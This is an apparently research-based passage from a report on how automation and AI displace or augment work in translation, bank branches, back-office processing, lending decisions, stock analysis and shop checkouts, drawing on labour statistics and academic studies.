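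Demand for human translators is steadier where an error could be dangerous or style matters. Among buyers of language services in China, 73 percent still want in-person interpreting and 60 percent want written translation, while 52.4 percent want AI translation. Peng says that no reputable publisher prints a machine translation unedited. But Cuennet, who translates from German into French for Swiss public bodies, NGOs and companies, has less work than before, and told Ara that clients now send only difficult texts because machines handle the easy ones.

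Canada's federal government has to publish in English and French, and its Translation Bureau is the country's main employer of translators. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, the bureau has announced that it will cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030. The government's duty to publish in both languages has not changed, so the law has protected the supply of translated text better than translators' jobs.

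There is less data on literary translation. The European survey found an increase in entertainment, arts and culture, but that category covers much more than books, and the cut in Čermoch's subtitle rates happened in the same sector. Transcreation also fell after ChatGPT on the platform that Yilmaz and colleagues studied. There is therefore only weak evidence that creative work will continue to protect translators, although literary translators who work directly for publishers may be in a stronger position than freelancers who sell slogans online.

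Beginners are the least likely to benefit from any remaining demand for experts. Teutloff and colleagues found that even in work that complements AI, clients wanted fewer novices. The translators interviewed for the Huxiu article said that clients choose only people with years of experience, but machines now do the simple, badly paid jobs that used to provide it. Trainees in Quebec may also struggle to find supervisors. Of the 48 respondents there who could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI and another ten were less willing than before.

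## Bank branches after cash machines and phone banking

The number of bank tellers in the United States held up as cash machines spread between the 1970s and the early 2000s. More than four in ten teller jobs have disappeared since 2007, as customers moved to banking by computer and phone. The number of tellers equals the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers in each, so each technology could affect teller employment by changing either figure.

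### One count of tellers

The table uses a single survey of employers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its later editions.

| Year | Tellers in the United States | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | |
| 2004 | 552,860 | +5% |
| 2007 | 607,960 | +10% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −10% |
| 2023 | 340,820 | −37% |

Mixing this survey with other sources can hide the fall in teller jobs. *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 342,000 tellers for 2007, but it comes from a survey of households and covers only full-time employees. Comparing that figure with the employer survey's 340,820 for 2023 would make it look as if the number of tellers had barely changed.

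Estimates of the fall in teller numbers since 2010 also differ. Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an article for the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job markets, puts it at nearly 30 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures show a larger fall of 39 percent. *Tellers*, a page in its careers handbook, gives 560,000 tellers for 2010 in the 2012 edition and 339,200 for 2025 in the current one.

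### More branches with fewer tellers in each

The United States had 60,000 cash machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. The economics blog Econlife (2015) reports these figures from a chart in *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015), the best-known account of the episode. Total US employment grew by about a third over the same period, so tellers' share of all jobs fell by about a fifth.

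Bessen gives two reasons why the jobs survived. The first is that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. At those rates, a city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches and 1,859 tellers in 2004, or 7 percent fewer tellers. To keep all 2,000, the number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent.

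Bessen's two figures therefore explain why cash machines did not wipe out teller jobs, but they imply a small fall in teller numbers rather than the small increase in the national count. Even the most favourable rounding of 20 and 13 leaves a fall of 1 percent. However, the national figures include smaller towns and start three years earlier, and an average across urban markets gives a small city as much weight as New York.

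The figure of 13 tellers per branch is also hard to reconcile with the official count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 552,860 tellers in May 2004, when the country probably had about 80,000 branches, or about seven tellers per branch. Urban branches are larger than rural ones, but probably not by enough to explain the difference, so the figures of 20 and 13 may include other branch staff. The 35 percent fall may still be about right.

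Cash machines may not explain all of the growth in branches. Until the 1980s and 1990s, American law restricted banks from opening branches across state lines and often within states. Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2025) attribute a roughly 50 percent increase in branches, and a fall of more than 40 percent in the number of banks, to agreements between states and deregulation since the early 1980s. That increase in branches is large enough to account for all of the 43 percent rise Bessen reports.

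The number of teller jobs that cash machines eliminated depends on why banks opened more branches. If the machines caused all the growth in branches, the city in the example would have kept its 2,000 tellers without them, so they eliminated 141 jobs. If banks would have opened the same branches anyway, the city would have had 143 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,860 tellers, so the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs. The true number is probably somewhere in between. A change in the law may therefore explain much of the result in this case, which is usually offered as proof that automation creates demand for workers.

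Bessen's second reason is that the tasks left to tellers became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time with customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell loans and other profitable services. This is an example of augmentation, though the pay data provide little evidence of it. Tellers' average hourly pay rose from $9.97 in 2002 to $11.36 in 2007, the year in the table when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted the most tellers. That 14 percent increase was slightly less than the rise in consumer prices.

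### When customers stopped coming

A cash machine does one of the teller's tasks, and many customers still went to a branch to use it. A banking app lets them check a balance, move money or deposit a cheque by photographing it, so they have much less reason to visit. In the example at the start of this report, a cash machine took over 16 of a teller's 40 hours. The teller spent most of the other 24 helping customers who came in with a question, a form or a dispute, and those hours also shrink when customers stay at home. Some of the work moves to call centres, which a later section covers.

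Making a branch cheaper to run also helps little once customers stop visiting. Suppose a branch costs $800,000 a year to keep open and receives 40,000 visits, or $20 a visit. If visits fall by half, the cost rises to $40 a visit, and a machine that lets the bank run the branch with one teller fewer offsets little of that increase. Cash machines made branches more attractive to open by automating a task within the visit, but phone banking made them less attractive to keep because it replaced the visit itself.

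The number of bank branches began to fall soon after the number of tellers did. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) report in *The Decline of Bank Branching* that banks opened two to three branches for every one they closed until 2010, when the total peaked. Their summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, puts the peak at more than 90,000 branches and the loss by 2023 at roughly 20,000. Closures have exceeded openings every year since 2010, and banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020.

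| Period | Branches | Tellers per branch | Total tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban markets, 1988 to 2004 | +43% | −35% | −7% |
| United States, 2010 to 2023 | −22% | −22% | −39% |

The second row uses figures of 560,000 tellers in 2010 and, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 340,820 in 2023. The row is approximate because some tellers work for credit unions, which the branch count leaves out. Branch closures account for about half of the fall in tellers. The rest happened in branches that stayed open, as fewer customers came to the counter and machines did more of the work there.

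### Phones against the other explanations

The timing alone does not show that phones were responsible. The financial crisis, bank mergers and a long period of low interest rates fell in the same years, and each gave banks a reason to close branches.

The first part of the fall in teller jobs seems to owe more to the financial crisis than to phone banking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 544,150 tellers in May 2011, almost 64,000 fewer than in 2007, although the number of branches was still close to its peak and phone banking was new. That loss is about a quarter of the total fall to 2023.

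Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, tested competing explanations for branch closures together, using data on branches in 3,143 US counties over 26 years. They measured a bank's technology by how often its annual reports mentioned it, and its financial weakness by the share of its loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. A bank at the 90th percentile for technology mentions was 29 percent more likely to close a given branch than one at the 10th. For bad loans, the difference was 30 percent. Weak banks also opened fewer branches, but banks with more technology did not.

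The financial crisis can explain only the timing of some branch closures. Keil and Ongena found no long-run decline in bank stability to match the steady decline in branches, and closures continued long after banks had recovered.

Mergers had the largest effect on individual branches. A branch of a recently merged bank was 21 percent more likely to close than other branches, and 215 percent more likely if the two banks' networks overlapped. Keil and Ongena's figures imply that about 3 percent of branches closed in a typical year, so the rate for overlapping branches would be about 10 percent. Adams and Sherlund found in *Where's the Branch*, a Federal Reserve study, that the number of branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024, but the average distance to the nearest one grew by only 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on population density. Closures of neighbouring branches would also explain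 why the distance grew so little.

But banks had been merging for decades before 2010 while the number of branches went up. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the earlier mergers took large banks into new places, whereas those since 2010 have reduced the number of both banks and branches. Something must have made merged banks more likely to close one of two branches on the same street, and fewer customer visits are a plausible reason.

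Interest rates matter because a branch earns the difference between the market rate and the rate it pays on deposits. If the market rate is 4 percent and a branch pays 1 percent on $50 million of deposits, the difference is worth $1.5 million a year. If customers insist on 3 percent, it is worth $500,000, which may not cover the branch's costs. When market rates are near zero, as they were for years after the crisis, the difference almost disappears at every branch. Other economists have used this to explain why banks closed branches in that period.

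Narayanan and colleagues studied which branches a bank chooses to close. Banks rarely set separate rates for each branch, so the team first measured how closely each bank's deposit costs had followed market rates in three past cycles and related this to the age, income, education and share ownership of people near its branches. They then used this relationship to predict how readily each branch's customers would move their money for a better rate. Finally, they compared branches of the same bank in the same year, which controls for anything that affects all of a bank's branches alike, such as its app, its bad loans or the national interest rate.

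In recent years, banks closed about 5 percent a year of the branches whose customers were most sensitive to interest rates, and less than 2 percent of those with the least sensitive customers. Over ten years, those rates would close about 40 percent of the first group and less than 20 percent of the second. Phone location data show that people in the rate-sensitive areas visit branches less often. Local growth in mortgages and small-business loans had little connection with closures. The slides *The Decline of Branch Banking* (2025) estimate that a moderate drop in the value of a branch's deposits (one standard deviation) explains a quarter of the decline in branches during the pandemic.

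They conclude that technology is now the main driver, because customers who use it move their money quickly and do not need a branch nearby. The evidence is indirect. Younger and better-educated people do adopt phone banking earlier, but they might also shop around for interest rates without it, and the study does not measure phone use at each branch. Banks also open more branches in areas where customers are sensitive to interest rates, since those customers are easier to win. Because the method removes everything common to a bank, it can show which branches close but gives little evidence of why the national total fell.

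Keil and Ongena's results also fit poorly with the explanation that phone banking led to branch closures. Closures were more closely linked to technology that banks use internally, for example to process information about borrowers, than to technology for customers, which was associated with more branch openings. But these results are correlations, and annual reports are a crude measure of how customers use their phones. A bank may also promote its app because it is closing branches.

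Digital banking seems to help explain the long decline in branches. According to Narayanan and colleagues, average deposits were worth less to banks in the 2022–2024 cycle than in 2016–2019, even though interest rates had risen, so low rates cannot fully explain the decline. Branch numbers have also fallen faster in Europe, where phone payments spread earlier in many countries, and the Netherlands has lost 85 percent of its branches. Mergers and weak finances influenced which branches closed first. It is still unknown how much of the decline would have happened without phones.

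### A bank that kept its staff

American banks could respond to falling visits by cutting staff. (A later section covers the job cuts that banks announced in 2026.) *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026) studies a Latin American bank that had promised to keep its staff, so it could profit from saved time only if employees used that time for other work. The bank had more than 10,000 employees and about 3 million customers. The study mostly follows account managers, who sell accounts, cards and loans and earn commission, rather than tellers.

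In June 2018 the bank launched an app for opening accounts, taking out small loans and ordering cards. The app automatically checked identity documents and legal requirements. Staff helped customers install it and received credit for sales made through it. All branches adopted the app within about four months, and the researchers used a form of difference-in-differences to compare earlier adopters with later ones.

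The number of products each worker sold per week rose by about 11 percent on average and by up to 20 percent at the peak. Most of the increase came from new customers. Hiring and departures did not change. Every branch had the app within months, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the later estimates are less certain than the early ones.

Staff used the time to sell more simple products, although the bank had hoped they would lend to small businesses, which takes visits, judgement and knowledge of local firms. The draft's graphs show no clear change in sales of complex products such as mortgages and investments, while some of its tables show a significant rise. In both, sales of simple products grew faster, so the mix moved away from what the bank wanted.

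The bank's scoring system explains why. Brandimarti and colleagues describe an account manager's performance score as a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × simple sales + w₂ × complex sales + w₃ × small-business loans

In an example with invented numbers, a simple sale takes an hour and earns 1 point, and a small-business loan takes five hours and earns 3, or 0.6 points an hour. If the app halves the time a simple sale takes, an hour of simple sales earns 2 points, while an hour of loan work still earns 0.6. This makes small-business lending less attractive by comparison, and the bank would have to give more than 10 points for a loan before an hour of loan work earned more than an hour of simple sales. In the O-ring model by Gans and Goldfarb, workers put saved time into the remaining tasks and do them better, but here they had little reason to do so.

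From January 2021 the bank judged account managers mainly on small-business lending, without changing the formal pay scheme. It extended this change to about 70 percent of branches by March 2023. Small-business loans then rose and stayed higher, while sales of other complex products hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the new criteria caused the increase, since a general boost to effort would have raised sales of all complex products.

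The study can't separate the effect of the new criteria from that of the new permission, because the bank also gave account managers responsibility for small-business loans that only specialists could complete before. Staff may have ignored these loans after 2018 partly because they could not finish one. The study also dates the change at each branch from the first such loan by an account manager, which guarantees a jump at that moment. Lending stayed higher for more than a year, which is better evidence than the jump.

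The increase was also modest. Newer staff sold an estimated one extra loan every 15 weeks or so. This figure comes from a rise of 0.059 on a sales scale that behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros, where one loan in a week counts as 0.88.

Long-serving staff adapted less, but in a more specific way than the paper's summary suggests. The table shows the approximate change in weekly sales for staff above and below the median length of service, about eight years.

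| | Newer staff | Long-serving staff |
|---|---|---|
| All products, after the app | +25% | +11% |
| Simple products, after the app | +26% | +14% |
| All products, after the new criteria | +15% | +7% |
| Complex products other than small-business loans, after the new criteria | +9% | −1% |

Small-business lending rose almost equally in the two groups, by 0.059 and 0.054, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Long-serving staff therefore took up the new work, but their other sales grew less than those of newer staff, who sold more of everything. After 2021, pay rose for the newest staff and barely changed or fell for those with the longest service.

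Brandimarti and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which learning takes time away from selling. A worker learns a new task if the discounted gain over their remaining working years is larger than the sales given up. Suppose a newcomer sells 10 products a week and needs two weeks to learn the work, while a colleague with 12 years' service sells 15 and needs three weeks because old routines get in the way. The newcomer gives up 20 sales, while the colleague gives up 45 and has fewer working years left to recover them.

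The evidence on managers is less settled. The researchers report in the text that complex sales rose by 16 points more under good managers after the criteria changed, but their table shows about 5 points, which is not statistically significant. The January 2026 draft is marked preliminary and is still missing some figures.

### Displaced and augmented work

| Change | Work displaced | Work augmented | Conditions behind the effect on staff |
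|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines, up to 2004 | Paying out cash and taking deposits | Selling and advising | Customers still came in, and new laws let banks open more branches |
| Online and phone banking | Most routine visits, including the questions and sales that came with them | Little inside the branch | Customers no longer needed a branch nearby |
| The Latin American bank's app, 2018 | Document checks and forms | Selling simple products | The bank kept its staff and attracted new customers |
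| The same bank's new criteria, 2021 | None | Small-business lending | Account managers could complete the loans, and the bank judged them on it |

Some American banks have also redesigned the teller's job. Kiernan describes "universal" and "relationship" bankers, who advise, lend and sell as well as serve customers at the counter. Employers now advertise almost two thirds fewer teller jobs than in 2010, but some of the lost jobs have probably become jobs with another title, so the fall in tellers overstates the loss of work in branches. The new jobs pay a median of about $52,000, down from nearly $70,000 when they appeared in the early 2010s. Only 4 percent of tellers move into the best-paid roles, such as loan officer. Many of those roles require a bachelor's degree, which 83 percent of tellers don't have.

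Tellers' pay rose from 71 percent of the median for all US workers in 2010 to 84 percent in 2025. The accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's study also became better paid, and fewer, as software took over the simple part of their work. But median pay rose 78 percent for both tellers and cashiers over those years, so a general rise in low wages is a likelier explanation than tellers' work becoming more difficult.

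The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 13 percent of teller jobs to go by 2035, leaving 294,500. It expects this decline because more customers will deposit cheques by phone, video kiosks will let one teller serve several branches, and improved cash machines will issue cards and detect counterfeit notes. Banks could manage the decline without layoffs, since the bureau also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change jobs. Its forecasts for this occupation deserve caution, because in 2012 it projected a 1 percent increase in teller jobs by 2020 even though it expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers.

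## Lending, back-office processing and analysis

Banks employ people away from the branch counter to process payments, decide on loans and analyse companies. Computers took over much of the processing first, because it follows explicit rules. Software now makes many lending decisions as well, and recent language models can do part of an analyst's work.

### Cheque processing on two floors

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) described in *Upstairs, Downstairs* how one of the 20 largest American banks, which they called Cabot Bank, computerised its cheque processing. They held 25 interviews with staff and managers, watched two departments at work and used the bank's records of productivity and pay. They published their theory of routine tasks the following year.

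The deposit department at one bank handled 2.8 million cheques a day. Until the mid-1990s, a single proof machine operator did all the work on a bundle of cheques from, say, a supermarket. The operator removed the staples, typed in each amount, compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the mistake if the two differed. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed each cheque and software that read the amount. By 1999 the software could read about 57 percent of cheques, and the bank had divided the remaining work among three jobs.

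| Job | Tasks | Hourly pay | Workers per million cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | All of them | $10.03 | 67 |
| Cheque preparer, 1998 | Removing staples, turning cheques the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer, 1998 | Typing amounts that the software cannot read | $10.00 plus bonus, up to $13.50 | 15 |
| Image balancer, 1998 | Finding errors in deposits | $11.00 | 22 |

The department needed 21 percent fewer workers for the same number of cheques. Average pay rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how large the keyers' bonuses were. Most of the former operators became image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support.

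The bank could divide the job because images made it easy to pass work on. Any number of people, in any place, can look at the image of a cheque, while the paper cheque can be on only one desk at a time. Another bank, SunTrust, sent images from many of its sites to a fast team of keyers near Atlanta. Better reading software was already reducing the need for keyers, who had the best-paid of the three new jobs.

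Nobody lost a job downstairs, and the department grew from 67 people to 148 as the number of cheques almost tripled to 2.8 million. At the old rate, that many cheques would have needed 188 people. This growth in staff is weak evidence for the productivity effect, because the bank was growing mainly by buying smaller banks, whose own staff had presumably processed many of those cheques before.

Upstairs, another department dealt with exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts, cancelled cheques and large cheques that needed a signature check. A separate group of clerks handled each type. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then cancel them, so three clerks would each see part of the same problem, and the bank might wrongly charge two fees. Before the cameras arrived, managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work. The clerks wanted one person to handle every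 exception on a customer's account, and the bank agreed.

The department needed 650 people to process 65,000 exceptions a day before the reorganisation, 530 after it, and 470 a year after the images arrived. Autor and colleagues attribute two thirds of the gain to the reorganisation and one third to the technology. That probably understates the technology's share, since managers redesigned the work in anticipation of the images. But the technology did not require broader jobs, since other banks that introduced it kept their clerks specialised.

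Pay upstairs rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50, or 27 percent, but the true rise may be smaller because the two figures may not cover the same workers. In the academic paper, the first figure leaves out the better-paid fifth of the department, while the second seems to include everyone. In the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same economists, both figures appear to cover lower-level staff.

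The bank eliminated 180 jobs upstairs without layoffs. About 30 percent of the 650 clerks, or roughly 195, left every year, so managers only had to stop replacing some of them. High-school graduates had held almost all of the lost jobs, and the bank began to recruit college graduates for those that remained.

### Reconciliation, document checks and compliance alerts

Cabot Bank had to decide how reliable the software had to be before it could record an amount without a person checking it. The software could misread a cheque, or it could send a legible one to a keyer unnecessarily. Misreadings cost more, because someone had to find and correct them later, so the bank adjusted the software to keep the total cost as low as possible. The same rule applies to any machine that can pass doubtful cases to a person. The machine should finish a case alone if:

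chance of an error × cost of an error < cost of a person's check

Suppose typing in a cheque amount by hand costs 2 cents and correcting a misread cheque costs $4. The software should record the amount itself if the chance of an error is below 0.5 percent. Suppose also that an analyst takes half an hour, at a cost of $20, to review a payment flagged as possible money laundering, and that missing a real case costs the bank $50,000 in fines and repairs. The software should close the alert without an analyst only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500.

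Language models can do some of the work that the software of the 1990s left to people. In reconciliation, staff check that two sets of records agree, such as a company's invoices and the payments it has received. Ordinary software pairs entries that match exactly. A language model can also read a note saying that a customer deducted $300 for damaged goods, and propose matching a payment that is $300 short to its invoice. In document checks, it can find the owner's name in a scanned company registration and compare it with the application form. For a compliance alert, it can collect the customer's history and draft an explanation of why the flagged payment looks harmless or suspicious.

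By the rule above, the first two tasks are more open to displacement, because an error often does little harm and may show up when the totals disagree. Alert review is better suited to augmentation, but that does not protect the analysts' jobs, because a bank does not receive more alerts when they take less time to clear. If drafts save 30 percent of the time, the bank needs about 30 percent fewer analysts unless it also starts to monitor more payments.

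Managers still have the choice that Cabot Bank had. They can have one group of workers spend all day reviewing the model's uncertain readings, or let one worker use the model to handle everything for a customer.

### From application to decision

In most American car lending, the dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders at once. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how the lender then obtains a credit report, calculates its own score from it, and uses software to approve the application, reject it or refer it to a credit analyst. The software refers cases that fall outside the limits for automatic approval or have missing or inconsistent data, such as a social security number that does not match the address. The analyst does not see all the factors behind the software's assessment and judges the case separately. They may call the dealer, ask for a larger down payment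 or require a co-signer. The lender then sends its decision to the dealer electronically.

A simple calculation shows why lenders refer only some loan applications to analysts. Suppose a lender earns $1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default. It breaks even if 23 percent of borrowers default. If the score puts an applicant's risk of default at 4 percent or 60 percent, an analyst is unlikely to learn anything that changes the decision. At 20 percent, the risk is close enough to the break-even rate that one phone call might change the decision.

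Lenders differ in how much they automate loan decisions. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit leave almost all of them to software. At Nissan's finance company, people decide more than half of the loans, and at Fifth Third Bank they decide all of them. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022.

The law also creates work when a lender refuses an applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender generally has 30 days to notify them. A lender that uses a complex model therefore has to trace each refusal to causes such as high debts or a short credit history. European Union data protection law goes further and restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Where it allows them, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review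 the case. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

### Machines against underwriters

The most direct comparison comes from one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013 alongside its human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans. The lender had randomly assigned half of the applications to the machine and half to people.

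Loans approved by people earned an average profit of 26.4 percent, and those approved by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2 percent. The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 points higher, and its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default. That 6.8 percent reduction implies that almost a quarter of the loans approved by people defaulted, so this lender's customers were much riskier than average.

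Part of the machine's advantage came from the incentives of the underwriters, who were competing with other lenders for the dealer's business. The lender required special approval and a higher rate when a risky borrower wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. Just below that limit, underwriters approved riskier borrowers and charged them less. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in this range was 8 percentage points (38 percent) lower. Paying underwriters differently might have achieved some of the same gain without a machine.

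The rest seems to come from the difficulty of the cases. In the version Jansen and colleagues published in 2025, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the machine's results hardly changed. This contradicts the usual assumption that software should take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

The lender randomised applications, but profit and default can be measured only for loans that were made. A machine that sets higher rates may lose some customers to rivals. The 10.2 percent is therefore a gain per loan, and the lender's total profit may have risen by less.

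The experiment also took place in fairly stable times. Khoei used two comparisons to test what happened when the pandemic made past data a poor guide. The first covers about 180,000 loans from Nissan and Volkswagen, whose software made the decision more often when a borrower's credit score was above a certain threshold. It compares borrowers just above and just below that threshold, who were otherwise similar. The second compares lenders that use only software with those that also use people. The table shows average default rates over the whole period, and how much more defaults rose on automated loans once the pandemic began.

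| Time since the loan began | Average default rate near the thresholds | Extra defaults on automated loans | Average default rate, all lenders | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | +3.6 points | 1.2% | +1.2 points |
| 24 months | 1.4% | +9.1 points | 2.9% | +1.9 points |
| 36 months | 2.7% | +14.3 points | 4.7% | +2.6 points |

The estimates near the thresholds, such as a 14.3 percentage point increase in defaults, are too large to take literally when only 2.7 percent of loans default on average. After three years, the difference in defaults at the thresholds was probably about 0.8 points. The method divides this by the small difference in how often software made the decision, which magnifies any error. The comparison between lenders gives more plausible figures, but these lenders also had different customers.

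Both comparisons point in the same direction, plausibly because payment holidays and government support had temporarily raised people's credit scores. Khoei found that underwriters responded by approving smaller loans for shorter periods, while the software kept relying on the scores. The gap in defaults narrowed within three years, probably because lenders had retrained their models on newer data.

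Lenders that still had underwriters moved only 2.6 percent more of their loans to them, since those underwriters were busy and new ones take a long time to train. Underwriters are therefore partly insurance, because a lender that replaces them all saves money every year but cannot quickly rehire them when its model fails.

### When overruling the machine helps

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders have more freedom to depart from a machine's advice. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used a service whose model predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Both groups still made their own decisions, and before the experiment their lending already differed from the recommendation by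 62 percent on average. The study therefore measures the effect of a little more discretion rather than comparing people's decisions with a machine's.

Suppliers with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 percent more in their portfolios than in the other group's. The whole gain came from private companies without social media accounts, for which the model had the least information. For other companies, the extra discretion made no measurable difference.

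Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders rose by 68 percent more than those of the other group. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the effect is very large for a small change to a screen and the order figures include projections.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020. From 2021 an AI system made all the decisions, but in mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers because the system was rejecting too many risky borrowers. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge those borrowers more.

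The system now uses more than 20,000 variables, processes some of the material with language models and image recognition, and writes a report with a recommendation. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

The researchers compared the profit on each loan approved in 2024 with the profit on the terms the system had recommended. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent. The changes raised profit in 52 percent of cases, but their effects varied widely. Officers added more value when their notes recorded things the system could not easily know, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they were behind their colleagues on approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They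 also made worse decisions when they were tired before dinner, when the application was complicated, or when the industry was unfamiliar.

These averages leave out two things that matter for staffing. First, the company had brought officers back to make more loans, and they did. The system had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans they approved. Second, the sample contains only approved loans, so it misses any money that officers saved by refusing applicants whom the system would have accepted.

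In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted. After that, officers' private knowledge added more value and their personal ties mostly did less harm. This resembles the Latin American bank in the previous section, where new criteria redirected account managers. But difficult cases and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

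A loan officer who approves whatever the system suggests adds to the cost of a decision without adding information. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

### Analysts against an AI and with one

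Stock analysts study companies and forecast their profits and share prices. Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst from company reports, industry trends and economic indicators, and compared its predictions with human analysts' predictions. The AI beat most of the analysts, and did best where there was a lot of public information. People did better on companies in financial distress and on those with many intangible assets, such as patents or brands.

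The researchers then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as an additional input. The combination beat the AI alone and made far fewer extreme errors. The final forecast still came from a machine that used people's work, so this result isn't evidence for augmentation. It suggests that analysts' knowledge is still valuable, but it doesn't show how many analysts an investment bank would pay to supply it.

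Grennan and Michaely (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, found that analysts who covered stocks where AI was more powerful were more likely to move to other stocks, put more effort into work that depends on social skills, or leave the profession. The most accurate analysts were disproportionately likely to leave, and they took jobs outside research, possibly because they had better offers there. This result fits poorly with the idea that automation displaces the weakest workers first.

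Both studies predate current language models. Merali's 2025 trial tested newer models with consultants, data analysts and managers, on tasks such as revising a financial report or testing a hypothesis with data. Participants given one of the 13 models earned 81 percent more basic pay per minute than those without AI. Basic pay per task was fixed, so they earned more by working faster. Their average grade was also higher, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 3.3 without AI.

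With bonuses included, earnings were 146 percent higher with AI, but the same work would have produced a different gain under another pay rule. A grade of 5 doubled the pay for a task, and bonuses added about 4 cents a minute without AI and 55 cents with it.

The gains also depended on the kind of task. AI added $1.58 a minute to total earnings on analysis and writing, but only $0.34 on tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as extracting figures from long PDF files and running tests on them. The $0.34 gain was not statistically significant. The participants used text chatbots with little access to other programs, so this result is a poor guide to newer agents that can operate a spreadsheet. The trial also recruited most participants through an online research platform rather than from banks.

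### Posts that banks leave unfilled

Banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI, Crosman reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (July 2026). A freeze is an easy way to reduce staff in departments with high turnover, as Cabot Bank found. If 15 percent of clerks leave each year and the bank replaces none, the department shrinks by 28 percent in two years.

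Other reports from the same summer seem to contradict this. Crosman's *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (2026) reports that the companies that deploy AI most are generally also hiring more people. Pizzolato's *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?* (2026) cites Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, who sees no systematic evidence of AI taking jobs.

All three reports could be accurate. Suppose a bank has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them in operations. In one year, it hires 250 engineers and advisers and does not replace the 150 operations clerks who leave. Its total staff grows by 2 percent while its operations department shrinks by 15 percent. Growing companies also tend to have more money for both AI and recruitment, so the link between AI use and hiring is weak evidence of how AI affects clerks' jobs.

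Bankers disagree about whether AI is reducing employment. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) describes a lunch at which a senior banker denied that AI was having any material effect on jobs, hours after Standard Chartered had announced thousands of cuts. Norman collected forecasts of job losses as high as 20 percent of the sector, and Morgan Stanley had recently doubled its own estimate. Forecasts by banks that sell advice about AI, or want investors to believe in their cost savings, are weak evidence of what is happening in their operations departments.

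The evidence is therefore enough to say that some banks are leaving posts empty, but not that they do so more often than they dismiss people, or that AI is the main reason. Banks also freeze hiring to cut costs or after a merger. They usually publish staff numbers only for the whole company or for large divisions, which hide a change among reconciliation clerks. The Cabot Bank study could separate the causes because it included the number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions before the reorganisation, after it, and after the new technology. With similar counts from several banks that adopted language models at different times, researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison.

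## Shop checkouts and store work

Shop cashiers, like bank tellers, handle payments and help customers with problems. At a self-checkout, customers scan and pay for their own shopping while one employee watches several machines. The share of American supermarkets with self-checkouts rose from 6 percent in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003, and by one industry measure 96 percent of grocery stores now have them.

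### Where a cashier's tasks go

| Task | Who does it at a self-checkout |
|---|---|
| Scanning and weighing goods | The customer |
| Bagging | The customer |
| Taking payment | The machine, which the customer operates |
| Checking the age of people who buy alcohol or tobacco | An attendant, who walks over to the machine |
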